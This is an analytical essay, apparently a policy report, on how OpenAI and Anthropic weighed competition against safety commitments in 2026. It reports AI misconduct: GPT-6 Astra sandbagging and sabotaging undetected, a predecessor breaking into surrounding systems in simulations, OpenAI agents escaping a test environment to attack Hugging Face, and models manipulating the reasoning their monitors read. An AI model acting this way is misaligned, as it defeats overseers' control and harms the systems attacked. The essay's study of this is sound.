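Whether this obeyed the rule depends on how one reads "halt". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls after the two-week pause. Arguably, those controls were the Critical standard, and work that met them could go on. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped everything until it had written the standard down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that on 18 August the company was still planning to revise the framework. On either reading, OpenAI wrote the standard,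 tested its own model and decided that the model had passed. Outside specialists contributed tests but could not block the release.

OpenAI encrypted GPT-6 Astra's files, isolated its test environments and monitored the model's written reasoning and actions during internal use. For the public version, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added software that blocks dangerous answers, and limited the most advanced hacking help to a small group of testers. When testers tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private companies looked for ways around the full set of safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI's own searches found new methods, which it then worked to block.

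The evidence on loss of control was mixed. In a simulated test with tempting opportunities to cheat, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of cases and Astra never did. But Astra was harder to monitor. When OpenAI told it to hide what it was doing, it could deliberately perform badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI disclosed this and released the model anyway, reasoning that Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor. A week later, it added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. The favourable results would be less reassuring if Astra had recognised that it was being tested, which OpenAI acknowledges is possible.

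OpenAI gave the same Critical rating to a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI supported the rating for both models on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models took over AISI's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run without human help. AISI had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. The result is strong evidence that the models are dangerous without safeguards, but it can't show whether the safeguards on the public versions are good enough.

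### Did competition decide the release?

OpenAI did not give competition as a reason to release Astra. In its announcements of 1 and 3 September, it referred to making the benefits of AI broadly accessible and to helping defenders find flaws before attackers do, and it did not invoke the clause about rivals. The closest it came to a competitive argument was in August, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI" (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)), but he was explaining why the company had tightened its safety practices.

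Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models the same week GPT-6 Astra debuted, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to look both successful and responsible.

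However, OpenAI had slowed down when its closest rival would not. A few days before OpenAI described its pause in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios, in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. He expected market pressure to help determine how long such efforts lasted.

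Rivalry probably explains some of the hurry, but no public record shows that it determined the release date. For Bing and GPT-4o, reporters obtained internal emails or accounts from staff. The evidence on Astra is mainly official statements, and OpenAI would have had good reason not to say in them that it was releasing a dangerous model because of Anthropic.

### Models that developers held back

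Developers have sometimes delayed releases even when waiting put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so it lost little when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for nine months because it feared misuse. Anthropic gave up more. TIME reported that the company had a version of its chatbot Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and won most of the public's attention. Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by a few months at most, as the models predict when only one competitor holds back.

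OpenAI also acted against its commercial interest when it postponed its open-weight model in July 2025. Gizmodo reports that the company had planned to release the model that week, while Meta was recruiting its researchers and promoting its own open models. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, its most capable hacking model, and in June it released a safer version on terms that one of its managers called "deliberately more conservative" (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

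These delays show that competition doesn't determine every decision. A developer seems most willing to wait when it can name a specific danger, the delay is short, and it can still sell a restricted version. Some of this caution is self-interested, since a dangerous release may bring lawsuits or a government ban.

Companies can also loosen restrictions after a launch. In September 2026 Anthropic updated its Mythos and Fable models after customers complained that the models refused too many legitimate requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company said its safeguards would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, and some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. The update improved the product without reducing safety if nearly all the old interruptions were false alarms, but if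 some had stopped real attackers, Anthropic gave up some protection to keep customers who could easily have gone to OpenAI.

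## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building stronger models if it could not make them safe. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for avoiding catastrophes. Anthropic later withdrew the promise, giving competition as one of its reasons. Seven months after the withdrawal, it updated Mythos and Fable to refuse fewer requests.

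### What the company promised in 2023

The policy consisted largely of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic needed matching safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. For example, Anthropic would have had to stop training a model if tests showed that it could teach a beginner to make nerve gas and the software for blocking such answers wasn't ready. The commitment applied even if a competitor was about to release an equally dangerous model.

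Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly undefined, because it didn't yet know what much stronger models would require. Anthropic (2026) says it had expected some of the later safeguards to be too difficult for one company, and had hoped that governments would be ready to help by then.

The promise had exceptions from the start. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version went further by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press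 the American government to regulate.

The rules had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards, including software that screens questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It did so as a precaution, without being certain that its model had crossed the threshold, and later judged the cost reasonable. Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

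### The argument for withdrawing it

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributed the change to a collective action problem. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It did not name the competitor it had in mind.

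A lone pause can make the world more or less safe, depending on how disasters happen. In the earlier example, two developers run risks of 10% and 20%. If the careful one drops out, a 20% risk remains. That is worse than the 15% they run together if only the winner's system can fail, but better than the 28% if both systems can fail. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest if a single winner determines the outcome, and weaker for accidents that any developer could cause, including one that is behind.

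The argument also equates pausing with giving up. A developer that stopped for three months to fix a known fault might keep most of its influence and return with a safer model.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI systems that could dramatically accelerate AI research, the policy recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even hackers backed by leading states couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical development work, use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour, and test its models systematically for dangerous goals. These are substantial tasks, but a company could complete all of them and still fall short of the recommended standard. Anthropic wrote of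 the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### When Anthropic would still have to wait

An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' conduct creates extra duties. Two concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the pace of 2018 to 2024.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
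|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control | Yes, if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, if necessary, until it does |
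| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

In the first situation, Anthropic would behave like the leader in the basic race model, who uses a lead to work on safety. Anthropic's duty to wait ends when the lead disappears, which is when that model predicts the greatest danger.

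In the second situation, Anthropic's restraint depends on that of others, as in the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed for the hydrogen bomb. One careless competitor is enough to cancel the duty. If there were four competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four did would be 41%, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each. If every developer had weak safeguards and adopted the same clause, none would have to improve first.

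Suppose that Anthropic is three months from finishing a highly capable model. One competitor is equally close and has shown that its safeguards are strong. Another is a month behind and has published almost nothing about safety. The first competitor's best safeguard would cost Anthropic three times as much to run. None of the three conditions applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, one competitor may be careless, and the better safeguard is too expensive to count. Even if Anthropic's own experts saw a 5% risk of losing control of the model, the appendix would not require it to wait.

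Other rules would still bind the company. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, admit when a model poses a significant risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. If it judges that a model it has started using internally poses significant extra risks, it must publish a discussion of them within 30 days. It has also promised to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse.

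In this example, Anthropic would probably defend its decision by arguing that it was adding little to a danger that competitors had already created. The policy would then require it to report how its safeguards compared with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it had done to seek regulation. To approve the report, its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy would need the explicit approval of the board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

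If the public version of the report left out important information about a highly capable model, an outside expert with no financial interest in Anthropic would have to review a fuller version and comment publicly. Those comments could embarrass the company, but the reviewer would have no power to stop it. Missing safeguards were themselves a reason to stop under the 2023 policy, whereas the new one requires the company to explain itself and leaves any decision to stop to its own executives, directors and trustees.

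### Four revisions in five months

Readers of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy wondered whether the company would pause only in the situations listed in the appendix. In version 3.1, which took effect in April 2026, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. That answers the question but doesn't commit the company to pausing in those cases.

Version 3.2, later that month, strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. One change made the threshold harder to reach, because a model now had to be able to replace scarce experts rather than only give significant help. Another made it easier to reach, because the weapons no longer had to threaten far more damage than COVID-19.

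The threshold for automated AI research changed twice. Under version 3.1, Anthropic would reach it if its models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI was plausibly responsible for much of a doubling in the rate of progress. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better methods together normally made training nine times as effective in a year, a doubled rate would make it about 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

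In July, version 3.4 made the second route harder to satisfy. Progress now had to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help, and twice the fastest sustained pace it had seen before AI contributed much. It also had to seem "likely" that continuing the trend would bring further acceleration, whereas the previous version required only that it "could". Anthropic said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". It also said it wanted to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. The explanation is reasonable, but a company has a conflict of interest if it can redefine a threshold it is approaching. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as the latest (Anthropic, 2026).

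### Similar clauses at other companies

OpenAI's April 2025 framework treats competitors differently. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to another developer only if that developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

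OpenAI therefore can't weaken a requirement without evidence about a competitor, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay without such evidence. OpenAI's arrangement is stricter on paper, but the minimum protection it requires depends on the least careful competitor. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attacks and a competitor's stopped 40%, OpenAI could lower its own figure to 50% and still keep its promise to remain more protective, although the other conditions might prevent so large a cut.

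Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is closer to Anthropic's new position. In it, DeepMind recommends some safeguards for the whole industry because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. It also warns that its own adoption may depend on what others do.

Meta's definition of the most serious danger depended partly on what competitors had built. Its February 2025 framework reserved the highest risk rating, which called for stopping development, for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's model already made the attack possible, Meta could argue that its own was not unique. The framework that xAI published in August 2025 relied partly on numerical limits that didn't depend on competitors' conduct, for instance that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of certain restricted questions.

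All these companies wrote their own rules and can change them. Competitor clauses at least make one reason for a change public in advance, so outsiders can check whether the competitor behaved as badly as the company claims.

### A promise that gave way

Explaining the change to TIME, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reports. According to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he also said the company didn't feel it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that Anthropic had given in to market pressure.

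Critics say the promise was meant for exactly this situation. A promise to pause is useful mainly when competitors are moving fast, investors are impatient and a company's leaders can think of good reasons to continue. A company that withdraws its promise under those pressures has not been restrained by it. Anthropic had also benefited from its reputation for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice.

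The withdrawal also followed smaller retreats. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. That May, days before activating ASL-3, it dropped the requirement that its security stop theft by sophisticated insiders. An article that month, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of going back on its word.

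Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied to some of this in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that the policy had always been open to revision and had included a specific warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself irrevocably.

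Karnofsky is right about the text, and anyone who had read the exceptions should have been less surprised. But on his reading, Anthropic could withdraw the promise as soon as competitors seemed likely to be careless, so it gave outsiders no protection against race dynamics, the danger they most needed protection from.

Anthropic's better reply is that it could have kept the promise in name by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy, but judged that this would undermine the policy's purpose. By admitting that it might proceed without adequate safeguards, it gave governments and the public a more accurate warning. The new reports may also reveal dangers that the old policy would have left private. But Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME he was concerned that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an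 alarm.

Other critics object to Anthropic's whole strategy. Amodei argues that a careful company at the frontier can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He accepts that a company in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the safety improvements do not justify the added racing. On his view, Anthropic helped create the competitive pressure it cites.

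### Was competition the real reason?

Anthropic gave two other explanations, and there is good evidence for both. The first is that nobody could say for certain when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended.

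AI research posed the same problem. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the existing threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Critics can reasonably point out that the company rewrote its rules just as one of them was about to apply. But Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its stronger models without waiting to be sure they had crossed the threshold, and it published one such report on 10 February.

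Outside evaluators have struggled too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

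The other explanation is politics. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous AI abilities would persuade governments to act, but by 2026 American policy favoured growth and competitiveness over safety rules. Some of the strongest safeguards also needed government help. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

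Direct government pressure is a less convincing explanation. On the day version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy appeared, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to drop its limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused. The disputed limits concerned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the policy did not cover. A company trying to appease the Pentagon would have been more likely to drop those limits.

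Uncertain tests and a lack of government support explain why the old promise had become hard to keep, but not why Anthropic chose to carry on when it couldn't keep it. A developer without competitors could have waited for better tests and adequate security. A developer with competitors risks falling behind if it waits, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for thinking that pausing alone might do harm.

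Profit could have led to the same choice. Anthropic had raised $30 billion that month from investors who expected it to grow, and even a monopolist would dislike an open-ended pause. Citing competitors who might be reckless is also more flattering to the company than citing investors who would object. No public internal record shows how much each motive mattered. The public evidence supports the conclusion that expected competition was one of the main reasons, since the company said so in a document that damaged its reputation for caution.

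Competition did not rule out every unilateral delay by Anthropic. On 30 November 2026, as part of a wider call to slow the field down, the company announced that it had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows human intentions and values). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that no safety incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence of the commercial cost, and six weeks is much easier to bear than the open-ended pause that the 2023 policy could have required. Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

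## The push to automate AI research in 2026

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Some of that code helps build Claude's successors. OpenAI wants an AI system that can do research largely on its own by March 2028. Leaders of both companies have warned that such work could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but they have continued it.

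### How AI could build its successor

Recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, works as a loop. One round might go like this:

1. Researchers decide what the next model should do better, such as finding mistakes in long programs.
2. AI agents propose changes to the training method, write the code and run hundreds of small experiments.
3. Researchers decide which results to trust and train a new model with the changes that worked.
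4. The new model is better at research, so it does more of the work in the next round.

If AI also chose the goals and judged the results, it could design and build its successor without human help. Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic's models are already very good at carrying out experiments. In one regular test, the company gives a model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026.

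The models are weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had its models suggest what to try instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model from five months earlier. This is progress, but Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better, and it used its own model as the judge.

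Human judgement limits how fast AI research can go. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and people spent 20 of them deciding what to try and whether to believe the results. If AI does the other 80 days' work in 8, the project takes 28 days. Even infinitely fast AI could not get it below 20 days unless it made those decisions too. A company with a competitor close behind has a strong reason to let AI make them, even though making those decisions is how people stay in control.

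### Why oversight could fall behind

Suppose that a model takes 12 months to develop and that each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. The next four models would take about 8, 5.3, 3.6 and 2.4 months. Outside testers who needed three months to examine each model would still be working on the fourth when the fifth was ready. These numbers are invented, and progress might not compound this steadily. Anthropic acknowledges that shortages of chips or electricity could slow progress, and that more training might not produce good research judgement, though it considers a stall unlikely.

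People also have to check more work, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than employees can read it. An early, small example comes from mathematics. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model on 6 October, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can examine a published proof for as long as they like, but a developer in a hurry may have already used a flawed result to train its next model before anyone finds the error.

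Monitoring may also get harder. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes while it works. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that this method is becoming less reliable. Advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning and can sometimes finish complicated tasks without writing any. OpenAI acknowledged in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

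### How much faster is Anthropic moving?

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, which published its findings in November 2026. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

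METR used an index that combines a model's results on many tests. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on the method. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR said this lower result could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its own figures showed, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The tests mostly involve tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out.

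METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Nobody ran a controlled experiment, because that would have meant making some of Anthropic's researchers work without AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but that Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

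Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It concealed evidence about a danger partly because of its rivals, so competition directly affected oversight. The motive may not have been purely commercial, since helping other developers speed up could make the race more dangerous.

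Anthropic had also told the public less than it told METR. In its public risk report in August, it stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible as a central estimate, but it omitted how close to two Anthropic thought the speed-up was.

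### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the research tasks its staff give them. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's researchers had changed which tasks they gave the agents, so some of the improvement may come from their choosing more suitable ones.

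The agents' abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded in 79% of tasks checking training runs but failed in 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement. When the company asked them about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with those ideas, but they said an OpenAI agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

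In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research under human direction. By March 2028 it wants a system that would choose more of its own questions and need less supervision. Setting a target like this in public gives staff and investors a date to work towards, even if the company misses it.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its own progress by October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could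 be true if AI's help had replaced other sources of progress, or if the acceleration had only just begun. They also show why outsiders shouldn't assume that what METR found at Anthropic applies to every developer.

### Anthropic meets its own threshold

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its overall pace and its expectations, not on what it had observed from current models.

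METR's figures are consistent with that explanation. One way to reach the threshold requires progress to be about twice as fast as before and twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help. METR's central estimate was that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI's help sped progress up by a factor of only about 1.6. Based on past progress alone, Anthropic was therefore probably just short of the threshold, though the margins of error are wide enough that it may already have passed it.

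Under the policy that Anthropic revised in February, meeting the threshold didn't by itself require the company to pause.

### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked systems they had not been asked to attack, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI also found that agents had compromised its own research systems. It regained control, so the incident fell far short of the permanent loss of control that worries people most.

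Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. His account is somewhat credible because he was using the incident to argue for slower development and had no reason to play it down. METR briefly and independently investigated how the agents had behaved. In a separate exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found weaknesses in the system that the company had used until July to monitor its agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but that METR had not verified this.

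OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training on 20 July and restored it with stricter controls. Anthropic declined to match OpenAI's two-week training pause, but by September Amodei was writing that every leading developer should act as though the incident had happened to it, and that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei has unusual access to new models, but this is a forecast, and the July incident provides little evidence for the amount.

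The public evidence doesn't establish that competition caused the incident. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months earlier. If so, they knew about some of the risk. They may have ignored the warnings because they were racing Anthropic, but they may also have thought the warnings were wrong or the fixes too expensive. An internal message that named a rival would help settle the question.

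OpenAI's later figures show how hard it is to slow research by restricting one model. On 7 August the company imposed extra security rules on Astra. In the following week, the computing power it used for Astra in one type of training and experiments fell by 59.2%, but the amount it used for other models rose by 17.2%. Because the other models were already using much more, the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers had expensive chips available and found other uses for them. The restrictions may still have made Astra safer.

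### From an employees' letter to a proposed law

Four public responses followed between July and November:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Who is bound? | Who checks? | Did anyone slow down because of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Letter from 1,171 employees | Nobody | Nobody | No sign of it |
| 12 September | Amodei's three steps | Anthropic, which promised to admit outside evaluators | The evaluators | No sign of it |
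| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies, but only morally | Outside evaluators and company boards | No sign of it |
| 30 November | Amodei's five principles | Anthropic, by its own promises | Outside evaluators; a government agency if Congress acts | Anthropic, by a few weeks |

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The letter describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, the chief scientist of Meta AI and a senior executive at Google DeepMind. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

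The letter is good evidence that people at rival companies see the race as a collective action problem. It is weaker evidence that competition left them no choice, because several signatories had the authority to slow their own company's work, and people can use public statements about rivals to excuse a decision to continue. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller developer, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

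Pachocki went further in early September, writing, as quoted by Kahn, that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, but he thought the need to build defences was the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. This is also an argument for racing if the defences are needed against other people's AI.

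Amodei's September essay proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators that access. Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Now, he wrote, researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two.

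Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Altman also supported independent evaluators with employee-like access. But until someone sets a date, a leader gives up little by supporting a slowdown for everyone. METR's estimate shows how fast Anthropic was moving when Amodei made his appeal, but it covers a whole year, so it can't show whether the company slowed in the weeks after the essay.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding". The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, but the text refers only vaguely to possible future laws. Amodei called the accord "a start". OpenAI still launched a range of products that day designed to give AI more independence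 in everyday life.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's November outline for legislation has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is the most novel. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the proposal for a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

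Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. It also announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

A 14-day wait to use a new model delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model lets them do 1.5 days' work in a day and the new one would let them do 2. In 14 days they do 21 days' work instead of 28, and they could make up the missing 7 in three and a half days with the new model. On the same assumptions, a 90-day wait would delay them by about 22 days. The delay is longer if the new model is much better than the old one, which is also when the extra caution matters most.

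The wait could be useful even if research hardly slows, because testers would have time to look for a dangerous flaw before the model influenced its successor. Whether two weeks is enough depends on how long the tests take, and the laboratory trials that Anthropic once relied on to assess biological risks took much longer. The company could also misuse the time by preparing experiments to run as soon as the wait ends.

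Outside evaluators could check whether Anthropic keeps this promise if they can see how employees use the new model, but METR's experience suggests they may not get that access. Partway through METR's study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. That division is one of the most useful things an outsider could know about a company that promises to slow down for safety.

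Only a law could impose the longer wait on every American developer. Passing it would be up to the Congress that convenes in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses, as Michael Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

### Who benefits from Anthropic's plan?

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that a company was trying to shape regulation to suit itself. In September he had praised the voluntary accord, saying companies were "accepting responsibility".

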